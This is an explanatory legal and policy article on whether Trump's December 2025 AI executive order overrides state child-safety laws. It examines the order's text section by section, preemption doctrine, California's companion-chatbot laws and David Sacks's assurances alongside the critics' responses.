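# Does Trump's December 2025 AI Order Override State Child-Safety Laws?

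## The claim and what an executive order can do to a state law

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), to tie some federal grants to what a state's AI laws contain, and to draft a federal law that would replace many of those state laws. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), at least 40 states enacted more than 149 key laws on AI and its risks between 2019 and July 2025. Some of them protect children. Dozens of states ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as Pfefferkorn (2025) noted in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, and states have begun to regulate chatbots that talk with minors. Commentators have disagreed since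 the week of the signing about whether the order overrides these laws.

### Two claims under one headline

Wilkins made the boldest version of the claim in *Trump Orders States Not to Protect Children From Predatory AI*, published on the technology news site Futurism. He wrote that many state rules shielding children from AI chatbots were now "on the chopping block". His examples were California's AI safety testing and disclosure law, and mental-health disclosure requirements and limits on data collection in Utah, Illinois and Nevada. The California example sounds like a general AI safety law rather than one about children. Wilkins did not mention section 8(b)(i) of the order, which bars the drafters of the proposed federal law from targeting state child-safety laws.

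Other outlets made a broader claim that didn't mention children. Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* that Trump had signed an order "to override state AI laws". PBS used the same verb in the headline of a report by Bedayn (2025), *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. Lawyers also made the broader claim. In *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, on the legal site Lawfare, Arroyo (2025) described an order "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of a patchwork of state rules. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), at the law firm Fenwick, wrote in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* that state laws on children "will not be invalidated", which suggests that the order would invalidate the rest.

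The claim that the order overrides state child-safety laws can mean two things. The strong version is that the laws are now void. The weaker version is that they still stand but are in more danger than before, because federal officials may sue over them or withhold money. Wilkins's article mostly argues the weaker version under a headline that suggests the strong one. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, separated the two in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*, arguing that nothing in the order shields children's laws from its enforcement tools, but also that the order "shouldn't change what states are already doing". The weaker version depends on the order's wording and how officials later used it, while the strong version is a question of constitutional law.

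### From Congress to the signed order

Congress twice failed in 2025 to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. The House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of its budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The last revision of the moratorium included an attempted exemption for state laws on "child online safety", according to Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI. In early December, Republican lawmakers tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025).

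Between those two defeats, on 19 November, the administration circulated a six-page draft order. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that it was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The draft did not mention child safety. Bullock found that somewhat surprising, since Republican-led preemption efforts had typically made some concession on the subject. The signed order mentions it twice, in the child-safety clause and in a line in section 1 that lists the protection of children among the aims of a future federal framework. The limits on the proposed legislation were also new, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

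Some of the wording used to criticize the signed order dates from the November draft. That month, Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) described an order "to override state AI laws", though it warned that an order would have far less force than legislation. Bullock openly reused most of his November commentary because he considered the two texts virtually identical in substance, and he set out the new child-safety language alongside it. The claim about children cannot be traced to the draft in the same way. Wilkins cited the signed order by its final title, so confusion with the draft does not obviously explain why his article omits the child-safety clause.

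### Why a president cannot void a state law by order

A president can use an executive order to announce a policy and tell executive branch officials what to do about it. An executive order is not a statute, and Bullock concludes that this one "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws".

The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports Bullock. Its operative sections assign tasks to the Attorney General, the Secretary of Commerce, the chairmen of two regulatory commissions, federal agencies and White House advisers. It does not command a state, a company or a court to do anything. Trump concedes in section 1 that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and section 9 requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

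Preemption requires a valid federal law, which the Constitution's Supremacy Clause places above state law. The law firm Steptoe describes three ways federal law can override a state statute. In express preemption, Congress writes into an act that it overrides state law. In field preemption, federal regulation fills an area so completely that courts infer no room for the states. In conflict preemption, nobody can obey both the state law and a federal one. An order to federal employees does not preempt state law in any of these ways.

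*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) explained when the draft leaked that a federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but generally only where Congress has authorized it to. That is a problem for the two commissions to which the order assigns work. The Federal Communications Commission has historically regulated telecoms and has never claimed significant power over AI development. The Federal Trade Commission's task is to issue a policy statement, which generally preempts nothing on its own. Neither agency can count on courts to defer to its reading of the statutes it administers, because the Supreme Court has ended Chevron deference.

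The order creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws, but the department cannot sue a state for disobeying an executive order. As the Brennan Center points out, it has to base each case on a federal statute or the Constitution. The state can go on enforcing its law until a judge agrees with the department.

Republicans made this point as readily as Democrats. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, was promoting his own AI rules, including restrictions aimed at protecting children. A few days before the signing, he posted on X, "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action." After the signing, he answered "It doesn't" to claims that the order blocks the states, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order*.

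Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticizes headlines from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian. He writes that executive orders are memos that tell federal employees how to do their jobs. Masnick is right about the law, though a headline can be less accurate than its story. PBS used "override" in its headline, but Bedayn opens the report by describing an order "pressuring states not to regulate artificial intelligence" and writes that the order does not seek to preempt child-safety protections.

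### The interstate-commerce argument

The Commerce Clause is the first constitutional ground that section 3 of the order gives the Justice Department for suing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued for it shortly before the signing in an X post that the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted. He wrote that developers may build a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks, and that this "is clearly interstate commerce", which the Framers meant the federal government to regulate.

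Sacks's argument has a gap, because the Constitution gives the power over interstate commerce to Congress, and Congress had not used it here. To invalidate a state law, the argument needs the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts treat the grant of power to Congress as an implied limit on the states even when Congress has not acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the doctrine's two main branches. First, a state may not favor its own businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors. Second, under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a version of the argument for AI in September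 2025, claiming that state AI safety proposals were unlikely to deliver the safety benefits that would justify their burdens.

The standard reply is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 forbids the sale in California of pork from pigs "confined in a cruel manner", wherever the farm is. California imports almost all the pork it eats, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers who sued conceded that the law treated Californian farms no better than others, but asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere. The justices unanimously refused to adopt one. The majority observed that virtually all state laws have effects in other states, and urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down a state law on this ground. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public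 Knowledge, cited the decision in response to Sacks. "States are, in fact, allowed to regulate interstate commerce," he told NPR, describing the order's legal theories as an attempt to bypass Congress.

*Ross* leaves the Justice Department little basis for arguing that state AI laws discriminate against out-of-state firms. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), two lawyers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, acknowledged in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that these laws generally apply to in-state and out-of-state firms alike. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, said in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that it is "difficult" to see discrimination as the purpose of rules driven by public safety or consumer protection.

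The *Pike* branch is less settled. Six justices in *Ross* thought courts could still weigh burdens against benefits, and a different group of five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because five justices voted against them, though on different grounds. The justices also left open what courts should do when several states impose conflicting requirements on the same firm, the question closest to the order's complaint about 50 discordant regimes. Bullock considers the argument weak against the best-known state AI laws but thinks the task force could well win a case or two. A law that burdened outside developers while exempting local ones would be an obvious candidate for a successful challenge.

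A child-safety law would make a poor test case. In *Pike*, the Court struck down an Arizona requirement to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, but noted that the case did not involve safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. A federal court did later strike down a New York statute on adult material online, in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, because publishers at the time could not tell which of their readers were in New York. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this reasoning no longer holds, since platforms can now locate users and adjust their services state by state. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law for certain pornography sites in 2025. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it supports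 the argument only by analogy.

Masnick pointed out that a big enough win for the task force would endanger the child-safety laws that Sacks had said the administration would leave alone. Nearly every state internet law, including those on age verification and child safety, governs services that cross state lines, so a court that fully accepted Sacks's premise would have no obvious reason to strike down only the laws the White House dislikes.

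### State law the day after

Trump's order left every state child-safety law as enforceable on 12 December 2025 as it had been the day before. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that the order "does not suspend or invalidate existing regulations" and that businesses should keep complying. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, advised that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Courts may still block some child-safety laws under the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Pfefferkorn treats that as a separate question, which states already faced before the order.

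Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risks, raised a concern that the law firms' advice does not address. He told NPR that even if courts overturned the entire order, the "chilling effect" on states would be huge, because all of them would now fear an attack from the administration. Fortune (2026), citing Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-privacy nonprofit, reported in June that state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. That is only partial evidence against a chilling effect, because bill counts do not show what legislators softened or never wrote.

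## What the order says about child safety, section by section

Only section 8 of the order has an exception for child safety. The order has nine sections and, by Bullock's count, just under 1,400 words. Sections 1 and 2 set out its purpose and policy, sections 3 through 8 tell officials what to do, and section 9 contains standard legal provisions.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Child-safety exception? |
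|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | No |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with listed laws | 11 March 2026 | No |
| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Assess whether they may attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | None | No |
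| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | No |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | No |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Prepare a proposal for a federal AI law | None | Yes, in 8(b)(i) |

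The FCC's deadline depends on when Commerce publishes its list. Commerce still had not published it by 22 June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's legal blog (WLF, 2026).

### Children as an aim of a future law

Apart from the child-safety clause, the order mentions children only in section 1, which has no operative force. Trump writes there that the federal framework, a law that does not exist yet, "should also ensure that children are protected". This is weaker than the sentence before it, under which the framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with the order's policy. It is also not a promise to leave state laws alone, because a federal law could protect children while replacing every state law on the subject.

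Section 1 then says that until Congress acts, the administration is to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" of the states. That passage does not mention children. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block lawyers Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) suggested that the order's line on children was meant to reassure the governors and state attorneys general of both parties who had opposed preemption. They found the line ambiguous and noted that the order contains no explicit promise that the Attorney General or the agencies will spare child-safety laws.

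### Lawsuits, the Commerce list and grant money

Section 3 requires the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with section 2. Section 2 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The test is therefore how much a law burdens AI development, regardless of the law's purpose, so a child-safety law that is expensive to comply with could fail it.

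Under section 3, the task force can challenge a state law for interfering with interstate commerce, for conflicting with existing federal regulations, or for being "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Its lawyers can act before the Commerce list comes out, but they must consult four White House advisers about which laws to challenge, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the post Sacks held when Trump signed the order. An adviser could argue for leaving child-safety laws alone, but section 3 does not require anyone to do so.

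The Commerce evaluation in section 4 matters most for the other sections, because several of them refer back to it. Commerce must name onerous laws that conflict with the section 2 policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum it must identify two kinds:

- laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs"
- laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

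Commerce may also name state laws that promote AI innovation, but the order doesn't tell it to leave any laws off the list because of their subject. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that Trump turned one public concern about AI, censorship, into an instruction to Commerce (the "truthful outputs" test) but gave no such instruction about child safety. The drafters knew how to write an exception, since they put one in section 8, but they added it only after the November draft and may not have thought through the other sections.

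Section 5(a) requires Commerce to make states with laws on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress created the $42.45 billion program in 2021 to expand high-speed internet. Non-deployment funds are those that states meant to spend on something other than building networks, and Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion. If Commerce listed a child-safety law, section 5(a) would not exempt the state from losing the money.

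Section 5(b) covers more laws and more grants, but requires less of the agencies. Each agency must assess its discretionary grant programs and determine whether it may make grants conditional on states not enacting AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. These include, but aren't limited to, laws on the Commerce list and laws the task force has challenged. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. A child-safety law covered by such an agreement would remain law but go unenforced, which is the closest the order comes to overriding one.

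Bullock thinks section 5 has the most potential of any part of the order to affect state legislation. He quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the debate over the 2025 moratorium that smaller conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can manage without it. If they are right, child-safety laws would face the most pressure in states that mostly support the president.

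### The two commissions

Sections 6 and 7 are narrower. The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission could therefore decide against adopting one, and Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that it lacks the authority to impose one on AI companies.

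The order requires the FTC's chairman to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. According to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the theory appears to be conflict preemption, in which a state requires what federal law forbids as deceptive. The firm doubts that a model has an inherently truthful output for a state to interfere with. Developers further train nearly all leading models to shape their answers, and models developed without care tend to state falsehoods.

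Neither section mentions children. A child-safety law would fall under them only if it required disclosures or changed what a model can output to its users, and chatbot laws often do both.

### The child-safety clause, phrase by phrase

Section 8(a) requires two White House advisers to jointly prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Under section 8(b), the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" four subjects, the first of which is "child safety protections."

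The phrase **"shall not propose preempting"** is mandatory, but it binds only the two advisers, and only in preparing this recommendation. It does not apply to the Attorney General, Commerce or the two commissions. It also could not bind Congress, which may ignore the proposal or pass a law that preempts state child-safety laws. The advisers do not have to propose a clause that preserves those laws. They could leave child safety off the list of subjects to preempt, and if Congress enacted such a bill, a court could still find that a particular state law conflicted with it.

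**"Otherwise lawful"** most naturally describes a law that would be valid if the new federal statute did not displace it. Read that way, the phrase only keeps the clause from protecting laws that are already unconstitutional. But the order does not say who decides whether a law meets that test, and many laws on children's use of the internet face First Amendment challenges. An adviser who wanted to preempt one of them could argue that it was never "otherwise lawful", perhaps citing the Attorney General's judgment under section 3. This argument would be easier to make against a law that the task force was already challenging.

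The order never defines **"state AI laws."** A state's general ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies whether or not someone used AI to make the image, may not count as one. In that case it needs no exception, because section 8(a) calls for preempting only state AI laws.

The phrase **"relating to"** is broad, which favors the states, because a law can relate to child safety without being solely about children. Bullock points out that "child safety laws" is a poorly defined category, and that states could reframe or amend many of the laws the White House most dislikes to focus on children. The clause does not settle whether a law that protects children in some provisions and everyone in others is fully exempt, so the advisers could exempt the whole law or only the provisions about minors.

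The other exceptions in section 8(b) are built the same way. One covers "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except for "generally applicable permitting reforms". The advisers apparently may not propose preempting state laws specifically about data centers, but may propose changes to general construction permitting rules, even where those changes would affect data centers. Another exception protects state laws on how the state government buys and uses AI. The last covers "other topics as shall be determined", without specifying who determines them, when or by what standard. It lets the White House add exceptions, but not remove the one for child safety. To remove that one, Trump would have to amend or revoke the order, which a president can do at any time.

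The clause would also be hard to enforce, because under section 9(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials. If the advisers proposed to preempt every state law on children and chatbots, neither a parent nor a state could sue them for violating section 8(b). A state could still defend its law against the task force or challenge a grant condition, but it would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

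### California's companion-chatbot law as an example

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, shows how the sections would apply to a real law. It regulates companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) described it as the first enacted companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors.

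LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) includes duties toward users of every age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. The operator must also maintain a protocol against content about suicide and self-harm, publish the details online, and warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From 1 July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how often it referred users to crisis services.

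Other duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Under section 3, the task force could sue over any of these duties if it had a legal argument. It could use the interstate-commerce argument because the law applies to anyone who makes a chatbot platform available to a user in California, wherever the company is, though the argument has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. It might also sue on First Amendment grounds, because the law compels companies to make statements and publish information.

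The same disclosures are the most likely reason Commerce would list SB 243 under section 4. The law requires operators to disclose or report information through the notices, the published protocol and the annual report. That alone does not meet the criterion, which also requires a possible constitutional violation. Courts generally tolerate compelled factual statements about a product more than compelled opinions. The notice that a chatbot is not human states a fact, but the warning about its unsuitability for minors is closer to an opinion and so easier to challenge.

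The "truthful outputs" criterion fits these requirements less well. A notice that a chatbot is artificial makes the conversation more truthful. The suicide protocol is a harder case because it could require a chatbot to withhold an accurate answer about methods of self-harm, which on a very literal reading alters a truthful output. But the order's example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which Trump claims may force models to produce false results. Withholding dangerous information is not the same as giving false information. An FTC statement under section 7 would have the same difficulty.

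Commerce could also skip both criteria and call SB 243 onerous because of its cost. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. ZwillGen's forecast shows how uncertain the outcome was. The firm listed SB 243 among the likely targets because it creates a state-specific disclosure standard, but it also wrote that laws focused on protecting children, a description that fits SB 243, were unlikely targets.

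If Commerce did list the law, California would become ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds under section 5(a), as far as federal law allows. An agreement under section 5(b) not to enforce SB 243 would have limited effect, because the statute relies on lawsuits by injured people and assigns enforcement to no state agency. A federal disclosure standard under section 6 might not affect the law much either, because it would cover AI models, whereas SB 243 regulates the companies that offer chatbot platforms, which are not always the companies that build the models.

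The child-safety clause would help SB 243 only in the legislative recommendation. There it clearly covers the duties toward known minors, and almost certainly the warning about suitability. The general notice and the suicide protocol also protect adults, so their coverage depends on whether "relating to" applies to the whole law or to each provision. California made SB 243 severable, so the rest survives if a court strikes down one part, which makes it easier to treat the provisions separately.

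A second California law, SB 1119, has since made that question more important. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 and that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and puts a longer set in a new chapter on children's safety. Operators must assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and by default must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no specified date, so on California's usual schedule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months earlier.

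The new chapter fits the words "child safety protections" about as well as any state AI law could. The remaining provisions of SB 243 fit them less well than before, because nearly all the duties they impose now cover users of any age. SB 1119 is also more exposed to section 5(b), because public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. The state would therefore give up a substantial power if it agreed not to enforce the law, and the child-safety clause does not prevent a federal agency from asking for such an agreement.

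## Are child-safety laws exempt? The White House's case and its critics' case

The claim that child-safety laws are exempt from the whole order rests mostly on statements by David Sacks, since the text exempts them only in the legislative recommendation. Sacks addressed the subject before the signing, at the ceremony and in a radio interview the following week, but his promises varied.

### What Sacks promised

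Shortly before the signing, Sacks posted on X about four common objections to preemption, which he called the "4 C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He concluded that "the 4 C's are protected." On child safety, he wrote that preemption "would not apply to generally applicable state laws", so states could still require online platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material, according to the Center for American Progress, which reproduced that part of the post.

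That covers fewer laws than it seems to. A generally applicable law is one that does not single out AI, but experts agree on little beyond that, according to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025). A general ban on child sexual abuse material qualifies, but California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, almost certainly does not. Bullock's example of a hard case is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying a musician's voice by any technological means, though legislators passed it because AI had made the copying easy. A child-safety law drafted that way would be just as hard to classify. Sacks's item on child safety also covered only preemption, not lawsuits or grants.

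Sacks went further at the ceremony on 11 December. He told Trump that the order provides "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations", but that the administration would not use them on everything. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted his example: "kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that." This time Sacks did not limit the promise to generally applicable laws, and he was talking about the tools the order gives the administration now, not about a future statute. CBS News' *Trump signs executive order to block "excessive" state AI regulations* and CNN's *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations*, by Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy, reported the same assurance. The CNN report added that Sacks later posted that the order "does not mean the Administration will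 challenge every State AI law".

The clearest version came on 16 December, when the radio host Hugh Hewitt read Sacks part of section 3 and asked about his role with the AI Litigation Task Force. In Hewitt's (2025) transcript, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, Sacks said he would meet with the task force to identify the most egregious state laws. He then volunteered that "there are areas that we will not challenge the states", plainly referring to lawsuits, and named child safety and local decisions about data centers.

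He also told Hewitt that those areas "are enumerated in this executive order". The order lists them only as subjects that the proposal to Congress may not preempt. But elsewhere in the interview, when Hewitt described the order as preempting the states, Sacks replied that it was "not the preemption itself" and that the administration would need a law from Congress.

His reading gets little support from the fact sheet that the White House published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The fact sheet states a general commitment to "the dignity, privacy, and safety of children in the digital age" and cites as evidence the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes that Trump signed in May 2025. It describes the lawsuits, the grant conditions and the proposed federal law, but mentions no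 exception for state child-safety laws in any of them, not even the one in the order.

### Why the promise might carry weight

The order leaves officials a lot of room to decide which laws are "onerous", and Sacks was well placed to influence them. *As US President Trump signs state AI executive order, legal questions remain*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described him as the chief consultant on all of the order's mandates to departments. The task force had to consult him, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, as did Commerce about its list and agencies about conditions on discretionary grants. If he says that the administration will leave child-safety laws alone, that is real evidence of what it intends to do, but not a guarantee, because officials had to consult him but didn't need his approval.

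The best argument for the White House's reading comes from a critic of the order, Riana Pfefferkorn. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, she accepts that section 8(b) nominally limits only the legislative recommendation, but she reads its list as an implicit statement of policy for the entire order. She predicts that the task force and the Federal Trade Commission will treat the list as an instruction not to interfere with the states.

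Part of her reasoning is that state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material mostly punish the person who makes or shares the images, not the company that built the model, so they barely burden AI development. Suing a state over child protection would also badly hurt the administration politically, especially while Trump's own supporters were preoccupied with the Epstein files. And the government has a limited number of lawyers. Dozens of states have laws on AI-generated abuse material, while far fewer have broad AI governance laws like Colorado's and California's, so officials who need to cut their workload can start by setting aside the subjects in section 8(b).

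Sacks told Hewitt that the administration would be "selective" and wanted to win the cases it brought. His example of a bad law was California's SB 53, which requires reports from developers of advanced AI models. He did not criticize any child-safety law.

Pfefferkorn extends her prediction to chatbots, imagining a state law that forbids them to give minors accurate instructions for making a noose. Such a law would technically require altering a truthful output, which section 7 of the order targets, but she doubts that the administration would challenge it. Her argument is weaker here than for abuse material, because a chatbot law imposes duties and costs on AI companies themselves and so conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" policy. Only politics and the shortage of staff would then deter a challenge.

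The promise also depended on Sacks, who stepped down in March 2026. Bose reported for Reuters that he was reaching the limit of 130 days' work a year as a special government employee. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and said he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. Two days before stepping down, he had called children's online safety the "most salient" part of that framework, though he stressed that parents should decide how their children use AI (Whitford and Hughes, 2026, *White House AI czar says parental control 'north star'*).

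Sacks kept some influence after leaving his post. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) described his part in a dispute that May over a different order, on voluntary testing of AI models. Sacks reportedly indicated at official briefings that he would not oppose the testing plan, then, according to Politico, told Trump he feared it would become a licensing regime. Trump postponed the signing. If that account is right, Sacks could still affect White House decisions, but the position he indicated to officials did not reliably predict what he would advise a few days later.

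### From "not pushing back" to "exempt"

Some reporters and lawyers soon described the promise as part of the order. The day after the signing, Deseret News (2025) reported that Sacks had noted "some exemptions" for state AI rules, including those on child safety. Anjana Susarla's *The Serious Risks of Trump's Executive Order Curbing State Regulation of AI* said, without attributing the claim to Sacks, that the order "exempts state AI laws related to child safety." *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, was more specific and so more clearly wrong. It said the order "specifically excludes" such laws "from being targeted for legal challenges", but section 3, which covers legal challenges, contains no such exclusion.

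Law firms made the same mistake in alerts to their clients. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* correctly placed the exception in section 8, but concluded that the order makes clear that child-safety laws "will not be subject to a preemption challenge". Hayes and colleagues at Fenwick cited Sacks's promise and said section 8(b) confirmed it, applying the words "not propose preempting" to the order itself instead of to the recommendation to Congress.

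Manes (2025), in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Curbing "Onerous" State AI Laws*, made a milder claim, that the order "expressly does not seek to preempt" state laws on child safety. An explainer in The Independent used almost the same words. Taken literally, this is close to correct, because the order addresses preemption of child-safety laws only in the bill it asks for. But a reader who does not separate preemption from lawsuits and grant conditions will conclude that the laws are safe from all three.

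Some news reports described the exception both briefly and correctly. In *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025), Route Fifty reported that some laws are exempt from preemption "via the proposed legislative recommendations". LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* likewise tied the exception to a national policy that Congress might pass.

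State legislators were making plans based on what they thought the order exempted. In *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*, Cabrera (2025) interviewed Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, who expected the order to leave room for the state's plans. He said of the list in section 8(b), "I have some concerns, but that seriously decreases my concerns." Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, was not reassured by the list and argued that only a law passed by Congress could guarantee that a national framework would meet the states' needs.

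### The critics' case

Critics base their case on the order's text. In *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*, the child-protection group PACT quoted Sacks's remark from the ceremony and answered that the order makes no exception for child safety when it threatens states with lawsuits. PACT is correct. Nothing Sacks said at the ceremony contradicts this, because he was describing what the administration would do.

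Casey Mock of Duke reads the exception the same way. In his article for NEPC, he writes that "the whims of David Sacks" determine whether the Justice Department sues over a children's law or Commerce withholds money because of one. Mock objects to the same influence that gives Sacks's promise its value. He warns that Sacks could decide tomorrow that a law is onerous, and suspects that Sacks considers every technology law onerous. He names New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Nebraska's Kids Code as possible targets. Both are aimed mainly at social media and other online services, so the administration would first have to treat them as AI laws. The Economic Policy Institute considers that possible because the order does not define artificial intelligence.

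Based on conversations with governors' offices, Mock also concludes that Sacks "seems to have been deliberately pushing misinformation", particularly to Republican governors, with section 8 as its "kernel of fact". Mock doesn't quote what Sacks told anyone, and whether the accusation is fair depends largely on what Sacks said. If he told governors that the order itself protects their child-safety laws, he was misdescribing it. If he told them that the administration would not go after those laws, he was making a promise about enforcement. Such a promise can be sincere without appearing in the order, since presidents and prosecutors often decide not to use powers they have.

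In the Hewitt interview, Sacks does both within a few sentences, so Mock has a point about accuracy. But the public evidence supports a charge of overstatement, not of deliberate deceit. Sacks had a reason to oversell the exception, because Republican governors were among the order's most awkward opponents. He also had good political reasons to mean what he said about leaving these laws alone, and he may have been speaking loosely about a list that does exist.

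The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group that had vehemently opposed the order, was more hopeful. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, its lawyers called the story of a child-safety carve-out "not the full truth", for the same reason as Mock and PACT. But they were relieved that the order does not penalize every state AI law, as they had feared, and they thought the meaning of "burdensome" was still open to dispute. The group gave supporters template letters to the Justice Department and Commerce arguing that child-safety laws are not overly burdensome. This is a sensible approach because the carve-out is an unwritten promise, and the officials who will apply the order could still adopt it. NCOSE also pointed out that Commerce must consult the White House's AI advisers but has no duty to consult advocates for children.

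### What would test the promise

Both sides can agree on what the order says and still disagree about how well child-safety laws are protected from it. Pfefferkorn thinks the order's effect depends on what officials choose to do, so a stated policy backed by strong political incentives is real protection. The Center for American Progress advises states not to trust tweets that the order itself does not back up. State laws are supposed to last longer than an adviser's term, and a state that relies on the stated policy has no remedy if the White House changes its mind.

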